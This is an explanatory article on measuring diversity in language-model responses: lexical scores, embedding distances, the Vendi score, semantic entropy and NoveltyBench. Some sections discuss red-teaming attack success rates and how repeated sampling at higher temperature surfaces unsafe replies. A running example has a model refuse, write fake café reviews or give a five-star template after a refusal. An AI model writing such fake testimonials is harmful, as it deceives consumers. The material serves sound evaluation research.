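# What counts as a genuinely different response from a language model

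## What is being counted when responses are called diverse?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. It picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different replies. Response diversity is how much those replies differ. Researchers care about it because a model that keeps giving the same answer is of little use for brainstorming or storytelling. Safety testers also need to know whether a hundred bad replies show a hundred separate problems or the same one repeated.

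Calling responses diverse requires deciding when two texts count as different, and researchers do this in many ways. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in their titles. Of these, 188 quantified diversity, using about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Some measures had several names, and different measures sometimes shared a name. Most of the papers didn't explain why they wanted diversity.

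### How a model produces a reply

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and samples the next token from them. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures the result as a tree in which every beginning branches into all its possible continuations, including refusals, odd personas and gibberish. The full set of replies to a prompt, each with its probability, is the model's output space for that prompt. This space is far too large to list, so a tester sees only a sample.

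Temperature is a setting that makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens more or less even. The program divides the tokens' scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose a model has two possible opening tokens, one that leads to a refusal, with probability 0.8, and one that leads to compliance, with probability 0.2. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33, and at T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06. As T approaches zero, the probability of the refusal token approaches 1.

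People often raise the temperature to get more diverse responses. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this increases the entropy (the standard measure of uncertainty) of a single token but can lower the entropy of a whole text. The paper's counterexample is a toy model that writes two tokens, each a 0 or a 1. The first is a 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is also close to a coin toss, but after a 0 it is almost certainly another 0. Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to start with a 1, which leaves the second token more uncertain. Over part of the temperature range, this outweighs the loss of randomness in each draw. With these numbers, raising the temperature from T = 0.1 to T = 0.2 lowers the entropy of the text by about 1%. The effect is small and the example artificial, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much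 it matters in real models.

A second problem with adjusting the temperature is that it can produce the right amount of randomness but the wrong distribution of text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data, and that its text still did not follow the data's distribution. Testers cannot change the temperature on some models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.8. Testers of such models have to get variety by sampling repeatedly or changing the prompt.

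Training by reinforcement learning also uses sampling. The model samples several replies to a prompt, a scoring program (often one fitted to human preferences) rates each reply, and an update makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Only sampled replies get a score, so if a bad reply has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, training will probably affect it only indirectly, through its resemblance to replies that did appear.

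Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a model behaves unsafely. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test cases in which they obtained the unsafe behaviour. The rate can change greatly depending on which of the two is counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally count goals, such as individual harmful requests, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If 1% of a model's replies to a request are unsafe, a single try has a 1% chance of success, while 392 tries, the number one well-known study allowed per request, give a 98% chance of at least one success.

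Temperature affects the two kinds of rate differently. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests through two Llama 2 chat models, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many requests that had almost no chance of success per try at low temperatures had a small chance at higher ones, which made at least one success in 49 tries likely.

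### Six replies about a café

Suppose a user asks for a five-star review of a café that the user has never visited, and a tester samples six replies to count how many are genuinely different.

| Reply | What it contains | Use to the reader | Did the model comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A refusal to review a place the user has not visited | Refusal | No |
| 2 | The same refusal in other words | Refusal | No |
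| 3 | A fake review about a wonderful breakfast | Breakfast review | Yes |
| 4 | The same breakfast story in other words | Breakfast review | Yes |
| 5 | A fake review about a birthday party | Birthday review | Yes |
| 6 | A refusal, then a five-star template with blanks for the dish and the waiter's name | Template | Yes |

There are six different responses if we count by wording, four if we count by usefulness to the reader, and two if we count by whether the model complied. Counting by usefulness treats two replies as one whenever a user who has seen the first gains nothing from the second. The usual terms follow the same distinctions. Lexical diversity is difference in words and word sequences, semantic diversity is difference in meaning, and behavioural diversity is difference in what the model does, such as refusing, complying or deceiving. Responses can be very diverse in one of these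 senses and not at all in another. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) notes that a model with random, untrained parameters might score high on lexical diversity while writing nothing of value.

Reply 6 is the hardest to classify because it opens as a refusal. A checker that looked only at the first sentence would group it with replies 1 and 2. That would still leave two classes, but the share of unsafe replies would fall from four in six to three in six. A checker with a middle category might put reply 6 in a third class.

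*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used a middle category of this sort to test how much sampling alone changes behaviour. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each across four temperatures, and had another model label every reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 5% over five runs at temperature 0 and 24% over five runs at temperature 1, so a single sample can easily be unrepresentative of how a model behaves. The share also depended on which model did the labelling. When two judge models labelled the same Llama replies under the same instructions, one model's labels varied on 32% of requests and the other's on 27%.

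### Classes and distances

All three café counts come from rules that sort texts into classes. Two replies are either in the same class or not, and the tester can count the classes and calculate the share of replies in each. Many other measures assign a distance to each pair of texts, based, for example, on the number of words they share or on their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar ones lie close together. Distances allow for degrees of difference, and the researcher does not have to list classes in advance, but distances alone do not give the number of different replies.

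To get a count from distances, you have to choose a cut-off. Suppose that replies 1 and 2 are 0.1 apart, and so are 3 and 4. The birthday review is 0.4 from both breakfast reviews, the template is 0.3 from the refusals because it opens like them, and all other pairs are 0.8 apart. Merging everything closer than 0.2 gives four groups, the same four as the rule about use. Merging everything closer than 0.5 gives two groups, as many as sorting by compliance did, but the groups differ because the template is now with the refusals. Agreement on the number of groups is therefore weak evidence that a distance captures the difference a tester cares about.

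Distances between pairs can also miss how much a set contains as a whole. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) gives an example using sets of three three-letter words. In one set, all three words share the same letter, so the set uses seven different letters. In the other, each pair of words shares a different letter, so the set uses six. In both sets, any two words have one letter in common out of the five they use between them, so every measure built on that similarity scores the sets as equal. The same could happen with three café reviews that all praise the coffee and three in which each pair shares a different detail.

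Averaging distances is nonetheless common. Estève and colleagues found it in 52 of their 188 papers, second only to counting categories, which they found in 78. When researchers average distances without first sorting the texts into categories, they in effect treat each text as its own category. The number of categories then equals the number of texts, and the texts are always spread evenly across them.

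### Variety, balance and disparity

That last question is part of a scheme that language researchers have borrowed from outside their field. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, looked at how ecologists, economists, energy planners and others use the word "diversity" and found the same three properties throughout. Variety is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly the items are spread over them. Disparity is how different the categories are from each other. Diversity increases when any one of these properties increases and the other two stay fixed.

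Suppose 100 replies to the café request are sorted by use. The variety is two if half are refusals and half are breakfast reviews, and four if they fall into refusals, breakfast reviews, birthday reviews and templates.

Two models can have the same variety, with four types of reply each, but differ in balance. Suppose one gives 25 replies of each type, and the other gives 97 refusals and one reply of each of the other three types. A common measure of this difference is the effective number of types, which van Dam explains as the number of equally common types that would be just as diverse. It is 4 for the first model and about 1.2 for the second.

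Two sets of responses can have the same variety and balance but differ in disparity. One set might contain four equally common fake reviews, each telling a different story. Another might contain an equal mix of refusals, fake reviews, templates and offers to help once the user has been to the café. The second set has greater disparity because it spans a much wider range of behaviour.

The balance case needs some care in safety work, because a low score can accurately describe the typical reply and still be a poor guide to what can go wrong. All of the second model's unsafe behaviour is in three replies out of 100, and those replies have little effect on its effective number, which is only 1.2.

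Stirling also argues that none of the properties is enough alone. Twenty beetle species are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar ones. Even counting categories involves a judgement about disparity, because someone has to decide which differences are large enough to deserve a category. Stirling proposed a formula that combines the three properties, with adjustable weights because he thought no single weighting could be right for every purpose. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, preferred to measure each property separately on a scale from zero to one before combining them.

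Texts have no categories as settled as the species that biologists usually count. Su, Wegmann and colleagues note in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) that researchers have to choose how to assign texts to categories. They can use labels that came with the data, let a clustering program form groups, or treat every text as its own category. The café replies have a variety of six, four or two depending on this choice, which comes before the choice of a formula.

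### Attacks, responses and failures

In red-teaming work, "diverse" may also refer to the prompts or attacks that a tester sends, the responses to one prompt, or the failures that those responses reveal. A tester might send 50 differently worded requests for a café review and get the breakfast story every time, so that diverse attacks reveal a single failure. Another tester might send one request 50 times and get varied responses, including refusals, reviews and templates. Even the three fake reviews in the table arguably show one failure, which is writing false testimonials. Giving out the café owner's home address would be a different failure, whatever the prompt was.

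Research on ordinary text generation has a partial version of this distinction. Following Kirk and others, Guo and colleagues separate per-input diversity (differences among several outputs for one input) from across-input diversity (differences among outputs for different inputs, with one output per input). An across-input score may be high only because the inputs were about different things. Neither score gives information about failures until someone decides which outputs are failures and which of those failures are the same.

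An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows that a success rate can rise sharply without any variety in the attack. They took 160 requests from an earlier evaluation and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with 31% in the earlier evaluation, which used one try per request and a different judge. The 83% figure doesn't measure how many kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared. Some of the requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so a "success" on those doesn't reveal a failure.

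Confusing the three can lead a developer to the wrong fix. If a developer collects 1,000 varied prompts that all produced the breakfast review and trains the model to refuse them, the collection covers one failure under many phrasings. That may be enough if the worry is that users will find new phrasings. But it gives little reason to think the model will stop giving users the template, because no reply in the collection contained one.

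## What do word overlap and embedding distance measure?

To sort replies into refusals, reviews and templates, someone has to define the classes and assign each reply to one. Many researchers skip this step and calculate a score directly from the text. Some scores count shared words, and others use embeddings. Three short replies to a request for help show how shared-word scores work: "I cannot help with that", "I can help with that" and "Sorry, no".

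### Distinct words

Early conversation models often answered with stock phrases. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found that four phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of a standard model's replies to film dialogue. To measure the problem, they divided the number of different words in all the replies by the total number of words, a score called distinct-1. Distinct-2 counts different pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams) instead, and distinct-n counts different sequences of n words (n-grams).

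The three replies contain 12 words, 8 of them different, so distinct-1 is 8/12, or 0.67. They contain seven different bigrams. Li and colleagues calculate distinct-2 by dividing this count by the number of words, which gives 7/12, or 0.58. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes the standard version as dividing by the number of bigrams, which gives 7/9, or 0.78. Two distinct-2 scores are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

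"I cannot help with that" and "I can help with that" have opposite meanings but share four of their five words, so the pair has a distinct-1 of 6/10. "I cannot help with that" and "Sorry, no" are both refusals but share no words, so the pair gets the highest possible score, 7/7. Li and colleagues knew about this limitation. They report in a footnote that adding an existing diversity technique to their own increased lexical but not semantic diversity. Their example is "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

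Distinct-n also pools the words of all replies, so it can't separate repetition within a reply from repetition between replies. One reply of "no, no, no, no" has a distinct-1 of 1/4, and so do four replies of "no". A high score doesn't mean that the replies are good. On Twitter conversations, human judges preferred the replies of Li and colleagues' best system, which had a distinct-1 of 0.051, to those of an older system adapted from machine translation, which had a distinct-1 of 0.098.

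### Why longer replies score lower

Li and colleagues divided the count of different words by the total number of words so that long replies would not have an advantage, but this puts them at a disadvantage. Every extra word increases the total, but only a word that has not appeared before increases the count of different words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that psychologists studying children's speech had run into the same problem by 1944, with children scoring lower the more they said.

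Distinct-1 can fall just because a text is longer. If a program picks every word at random from a list of 1,000 equally likely words, it will use about 95 different ones in a 100-word text, for a distinct-1 of 0.95. In 1,000 words it will use about 632, for a score of 0.63. In 10,000 words it will use practically the whole list, for a score of 0.10, even though it chooses words in the same way each time.

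This matters in safety testing because refusals are often shorter than compliant answers. A model that refuses every request in a few words can easily get a higher distinct-1 score than one that writes a long, different review each time.

Liu and colleagues' correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides the number of different words by the number that random drawing would be expected to produce:

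EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. The term ((V − 1)/V)^C is the chance that a particular word never comes up in C draws, so the denominator is the expected number of different words that come up at least once. The random program scores about 1 at all three lengths. The correction can also separate systems that tie on the original score. Two of the dialogue systems Liu and colleagues compared had a distinct-1 of 2.35%, but their replies averaged 8.7 and 9.9 words, and their adjusted scores were 4.80% and 5.23%, respectively.

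The formula assumes that all words are equally likely, which is never true of real text. Liu and colleagues hoped that length would affect real text in about the same proportion. The adjustment worked on film subtitles, but on Twitter data the adjusted score still fell as texts got longer. The researchers suggest that Twitter's length limit leads people to pack more into short posts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates the result by calling the adjusted score length-independent.

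The correction also does very little for small samples. Liu and colleagues recommend a vocabulary size of about 30,000. With their figure of 30,522, the expected number of different words in a 12-word sample is 11.998, so the three replies still score 0.67. Even for 1,000 words, the expected number is 984, while real text of that length has fewer different words because it repeats words like "the" and "of" many times. Most of the length effect therefore probably remains in a test with a few dozen short replies.

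### Overlap between replies

Self-BLEU compares replies with each other instead of pooling their words. It adapts BLEU, a score for comparing machine translations with reference translations. BLEU finds the share of a text's words, bigrams and longer sequences that also appear in the references, takes the geometric mean of these shares, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the references. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) applied BLEU to each text in a set, using all the others as references, and averaged the scores. A high Self-BLEU means low diversity, the reverse of distinct-n.

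Four of the five words and two of the four bigrams in "I cannot help with that" appear in the other replies. Its score with sequences of up to two words is the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.63. "I can help with that" also gets 0.63 and "Sorry, no" gets 0, so the average is 0.42. With sequences of up to four words, all three replies get 0, because no four-word sequence appears twice and a geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero. This makes the same set look as diverse as possible. Some programs replace the zeros with small positive numbers, which gives a different result again.

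The choice of sequence length can also change which model looks more diverse. Zhu and colleagues tested two text generators, LeakGAN and TextGAN, using Self-BLEU, where a higher score indicates less diversity. LeakGAN looked less diverse than TextGAN with sequences of up to two words (0.966 against 0.942), more diverse with up to three (0.913 against 0.931), and less diverse again with up to four (0.848 against 0.804).

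Published Self-BLEU scores may not be comparable even when the sequence length is the same. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no standard implementation and very large differences between the versions in use. The original code may include each text among its own references, which would make any set look repetitive because every text matches itself perfectly.

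Self-BLEU is also slow on large sets because it compares every text with all the others. A faster way to detect repetition is to compress the whole set with a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that this captures much the same information as slower overlap scores, and recommends reporting the compression result together with Self-BLEU and the repetition of long word sequences. All of these measure wording, so none would group the refusals "Sorry, no" and "I cannot help with that".

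### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings make it possible to compare texts that share no words. Each embedding is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The distance is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

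The meaning of an embedding distance depends on how the embedding model was trained. Opposite meanings don't generally produce opposite vectors. A model that mainly captures topic may put "I can help with that" very close to "I cannot help with that", since both are about giving help.

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance over all pairs of responses in a set. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) uses it as the main measure of diversity in sets of 150 slogans, stories or uses for everyday objects. Asking the model to make its response stand out from others it might give consistently raised the mean distance, by 0.04 to 0.06 depending on the model. That increase doesn't show how many more ideas the sets contained.

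A set with fewer kinds of item can have a higher mean distance. Suppose a set has two vectors pointing north and two pointing south. Of the six pairs, two are identical (distance 0) and four are opposite (distance 2), so the mean is 8/6, or about 1.33. A second set has four different vectors, all at right angles to each other, which is possible in four or more dimensions. Every pair is at distance 1, so the mean is only 1.

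The reason is that, for vectors of length 1, the mean cosine distance depends only on the number of vectors and the length of their sum. If the n vectors add up to a vector of length L, the mean pairwise distance is

1 − (L² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The score is highest when the vectors cancel out and L is 0. The two opposite pairs cancel out, so they score 1.33, the maximum for four vectors. Four different vectors pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron also cancel out and score 1.33. Mean pairwise distance therefore doesn't distinguish between these two sets, although one of them consists of duplicates.

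*Measuring Diversity* (2024) proposes three axioms that would rule out this kind of result. Diversity should rise when any distance in the set increases and the others stay the same (monotonicity). It should rise when an item that differs from all the others replaces a duplicate (uniqueness). It should not jump when distances change slightly (continuity). Mean pairwise distance violates uniqueness, because replacing one of the north vectors with one pointing east adds a third direction but lowers the mean from 1.33 to 1.17.

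*Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) constructs a measure that satisfies all three axioms for points in ordinary Euclidean space. Adding a new point raises the score, but adding an exact copy leaves it unchanged, so the measure ignores how often each reply occurs. A set with 97 identical refusals and three other replies gets the same score as a set with one copy of each of those four. The measure is therefore suited to testing what a model can produce, but not what it usually produces.

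### The Vendi score

The Vendi score is an attempt to turn similarities into an effective number of different items. Friedman and Dieng begin with a function, called a kernel, that gives the similarity of any two texts. They put the similarities of all n texts into a table K with n rows and n columns, divide every entry by n, and calculate the eigenvalues of the result. The eigenvalues, written λ, show how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. Every text must have a similarity of 1 to itself, and the kernel must never produce negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalues then add up to 1, so they can serve as shares in the usual formula for entropy:

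Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

If all n texts are completely dissimilar, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. When texts fall into classes, with similarity 1 inside a class and 0 between classes, the nonzero eigenvalues are the classes' shares of the texts, and the score is the effective number of types described earlier. For 90 identical refusals and 10 identical reviews, the score is about 1.4.

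An effective number is easier to interpret than an average distance. In a large set of texts divided equally among completely dissimilar kinds, the mean distance is about 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight, so each doubling adds less. The Vendi score goes from 2 to 4 to 8. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, saw a similar pattern when they measured 1,000 lines of news and then mixed in scientific abstracts, GitHub text and YouTube text, keeping the total at 1,000. The mean distance rose from 0.81 to 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95, while the Vendi score rose from 90 to 138, 179 and 203.

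The Vendi score can also distinguish sets that combine features differently but have the same mean pairwise distance. Suppose each café review tells a breakfast or a birthday story in a gushing or a dry tone. Two reviews are 0 apart if they share both features, 0.5 apart if they share one and 1 apart if they share neither. One set of four reviews has all four combinations. Another has two gushing breakfast reviews and two dry birthday reviews. The mean pairwise distance is 0.67 in both sets, but the Vendi score is 2.8 for the first set and 2 for the second.

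The Vendi score, however, is wrong for the opposite vectors. With cosine similarity as the kernel, it correctly gives the four orthogonal vectors a score of 4, but it gives the two opposite pairs a score of 1, as if all four vectors were identical, when the score should be 2. Reversing a vector only changes the signs in its row and column of K, which doesn't affect the eigenvalues, so the score counts north and south as a single direction.

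The choice of kernel causes this problem, and other kernels avoid it. One averages the cosine similarity with 1, so that opposite vectors have a similarity of 0 and orthogonal ones a similarity of 0.5. Another makes similarity fall quickly with distance, for example as exp(−5d), where d is the cosine distance. The table gives the scores for the two sets of four vectors and for a pair of near-paraphrases whose embeddings are 0.1 apart.

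| Measure | Two opposite pairs | Four orthogonal vectors | Two near-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Vendi score, cosine kernel | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Vendi score, cosine averaged with 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Vendi score, exp(−5d) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The kernel exp(−5d) gives the right answer for both sets of four, but it also counts two near-paraphrases as 1.6 different texts. With a larger number in place of 5, they would count as almost 2. Choosing a kernel is therefore much like choosing a cut-off for merging replies, because both require deciding how far apart two texts must be to count as different. Friedman and Dieng present the free choice of kernel as a strength, because users can supply any notion of similarity they want. But it makes a Vendi score hard to interpret unless the researcher reports both the embedding model and the kernel.

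Exact opposites are a deliberately extreme case. Replies to one prompt are more likely to have embeddings that point in roughly similar directions, so the cosine kernel may do little harm with them. Still, researchers can use artificial examples like this to check any proposed measure, by running it on a few sets with a known number of kinds before trusting it on real replies.

### Four families of measures

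Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score are two of many options. Su and colleagues collected 21 embedding measures and sorted them into four families by the type of calculation:

- Distance-based measures summarise the distances between pairs, for example by taking their average, the largest one, or the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour.
- Geometry-based measures treat the embeddings as a cloud of points and describe its size or shape, for example by its volume or the typical distance from its centre.
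- Distribution-based measures describe how evenly the texts fill the space. The Vendi score belongs here, as does a measure that divides a flattened map of the embeddings into squares and calculates the entropy of the counts.
- Graph-based measures link the texts into a network and describe the network. One example is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every text.

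The table applies one or two measures from each family to the same two sets of vectors, using cosine distance throughout.

| Family | Measure | Two opposite pairs | Four orthogonal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Mean pairwise distance | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Distance | Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0 | 1.00 |
| Geometry | Squared volume spanned by the vectors | 0 | 1.00 |
| Geometry | Mean distance to the most central vector | 1.00 | 0.75 |
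| Distribution | Vendi score, cosine kernel | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Graph | Length of minimum spanning tree | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Measures in the same family can disagree about which set is more diverse, so a measure's family is little help in predicting how it will behave. Su and colleagues also found both strong and weak measures in several families in their benchmark tests. The boundaries between families are somewhat arbitrary too. For example, graph entropy calculates how evenly each text's distances to the other texts are spread, then adds up the results. Su and colleagues call it graph-based because its inventors did, but note that it could equally count as distribution-based.

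The measures in the table disagree because they capture different properties. Distance to the nearest neighbour shows whether replies have near-duplicates. It drops to zero if every reply has an exact copy, even when the set contains many different kinds of reply. The length of the spanning tree shows how widely the replies are spread, and exact copies add nothing to it. Both tree length and graph entropy grow as new texts are added, so neither allows a fair comparison between a set of 50 replies and a set of 500.

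Papers also sometimes use the same name for different measures. Su and colleagues found that "Remote-Clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their average in another. The two versions always give the same ranking when the sets are the same size, but may not when the sizes differ.

### Meaning and style

The choice of embedding model can matter more than the choice of formula. Su and colleagues used their *emb-diversity* tool to compare 826 essays by people with 826 essays by language models on the same questions. They embedded all the essays twice, once with a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together and once with a model trained to place texts with similar writing styles close together.

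| Embedding | Essays written by | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Graph entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | People | 0.825 | 89.0 | 5539.1 |
| Meaning | Models | 0.824 | 83.8 | 5538.9 |
| Style | People | 0.348 | 3.3 | 5369.2 |
| Style | Models | 0.089 | 1.57 | 5319.6 |

The human essays are only slightly more diverse than the other group in meaning, but they are clearly more diverse in style, with a mean distance about four times as large. Scores from the two embeddings can't be compared with each other because each model has its own scale, so a Vendi score of 89 for meaning and 3.3 for style does not show that people vary their content more than their style.

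Both groups answered the same wide range of questions, so much of the variety in content was probably across-input diversity, which comes from the questions. The near-tie on meaning could therefore occur even if the model gave nearly the same answer each time it was asked the same question. The gap in style is harder to attribute to the questions, because the human essays varied much more in style even though both groups answered the same ones.

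Two embeddings can rank the same two sets of responses in opposite orders. Suppose one set has four café reviews that all tell the breakfast story, one each in formal, slangy, terse and gushing prose, and the other has four gushing reviews that tell different stories. An embedding that captured only style would rank the first set as more diverse, while one that captured only meaning would rank the second as more diverse. Each ranking would be correct for the property it measures, but the style ranking would mislead a tester looking for different kinds of unsafe content.

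Embeddings may also leave out part of the text. Most embedding models have a maximum input length, and Su and colleagues warn that they cut off anything beyond it. Their tool can instead split a long text into pieces, embed each piece and combine the results. Without a step like this, a long reply that opens with a refusal and later supplies a fake review could get the same embedding as a reply that only refuses.

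## When do two responses count as the same answer or the same behaviour?

Researchers can write a rule for when two replies are the same and use it to sort a sample of replies into classes, instead of choosing a cut-off distance.

### Mutual entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The café opened on 1 October 1998" entails "The café opened in 1998", but not the other way round. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) count two answers as the same if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context matters because the word "Paris" entails nothing by itself but is a complete answer to "What is the capital of France?" They check each pair of answers in both directions with a small language model trained to recognise entailment.

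Kuhn and colleagues wanted to know when a model is unsure of its answer. A model that is equally likely to write "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" has an uncertain wording but a certain answer. They therefore add up the probabilities of all the answers in a class and calculate the entropy of the classes, which they call semantic entropy:

Semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

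Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers in class c. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Counting these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers leaves two classes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and lowers the entropy to 0.33. These entropies correspond to about 2.6 and 1.4 effective answers.

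Some companies do not reveal the probabilities of their models' answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses a discrete version, in which p(c) is the share of sampled answers that fall in class c. Sorting the six café replies by their use to the reader gives classes of two, two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.33, or 3.8 effective classes. Sorting them by compliance gives classes of two and four, with an entropy of 0.64, or 1.9 effective classes.

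The discrete version tends to be too low for small samples because it leaves out classes that did not appear in them. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* by comparing estimates from small samples with a more exact calculation from 100 samples. In a simple model with a few common classes and a tail of rarer ones, they expect ten samples to miss at least one class whenever there are more than four classes.

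Mutual entailment works well for short factual answers. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the entailment model's judgements matched their labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could identify questions that a model would get wrong. It was higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on wording.

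The rule is less reliable when answers differ in detail. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that said a television service launched "in 1998" in one sample and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The clustering program put the year and the full date in separate clusters, so the model appeared uncertain even though its answers were consistent. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) notes that requiring entailment in both directions can create more classes than necessary. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), two correct descriptions of heating ice failed the test because they presented the information in a different order. That paper proposes averaging the similarity of embeddings instead, which has the same problems as mean pairwise distance.

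Mutual entailment is an even less reliable test for longer texts. If one version of the breakfast review mentions free coffee refills and the other does not, they do not entail each other, although most readers would call them the same review. The test is harder still to apply to the template, because a sentence with blanks is neither true nor false. Farquhar and colleagues handled long biographies by breaking them into single claims, turning each claim into a question and measuring the entropy of the answers. This works for facts about a person's life, but the right questions for an invented story are less clear.

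Some researchers use semantic entropy to measure creativity, where a high score is good. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that its correlation with word-based diversity scores varied from one dataset to another. The paper's explanation is that semantic entropy measures ideas, while the other scores measure wording. That may be right, but the correlation would also vary if semantic entropy were a noisy measure.

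### Functional equivalence and NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) groups responses by their use to the reader, as in the café example, and calls this rule functional equivalence. Under it, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent, as are, generally, responses that differ only in style, tone or length.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers. The researchers wrote 100 of them, in four groups: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with several correct answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing ("Tell me a riddle") and matters of opinion ("What's the best car to get in 2023?"). The other 1,000 come from real ChatGPT conversations, which the researchers filtered with GPT-4o for requests that allow varied answers.

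To apply the rule automatically, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses as equivalent or different. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 100. The paper gives its accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix.

The program then takes the responses one at a time and compares each with one randomly chosen member of every existing class. It adds the response to the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. The distinct-k score is the number of classes among k responses. It is unrelated to distinct-n, which counts word sequences.

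A second score, utility-k, also takes quality into account. It imagines a user who looks at responses one after another and, after each, asks for another with probability p:

utility-k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new(i) × u(i)

The sum runs over the k responses. The term new(i) is 1 if response i starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and u(i) is a separate scoring model's estimate of the response's quality, from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8, so early responses count for more. With three responses of quality 8, the score is 8 if all three are different, 5.9 if only the third is a repeat and 5.4 if only the second is. A model that gives the same answer ten times scores 2.2, even if that answer has a quality of 10.

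Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, sampling ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1.

| Models | Number tested | Distinct responses out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude 3 and 3.5 | 3 | 1.76–2.04 | 2.36–2.67 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 2 | 2.65–2.88 | 3.11–3.27 |
| Google Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 | 4 | 1.85–2.83 | 2.64–3.20 |
| Cohere Command R | 3 | 2.68–3.58 | 2.98–3.35 |
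| Google Gemma 2 | 3 | 3.03–5.66 | 3.77–4.63 |
| Meta Llama 3 | 5 | 2.49–6.74 | 2.81–3.76 |

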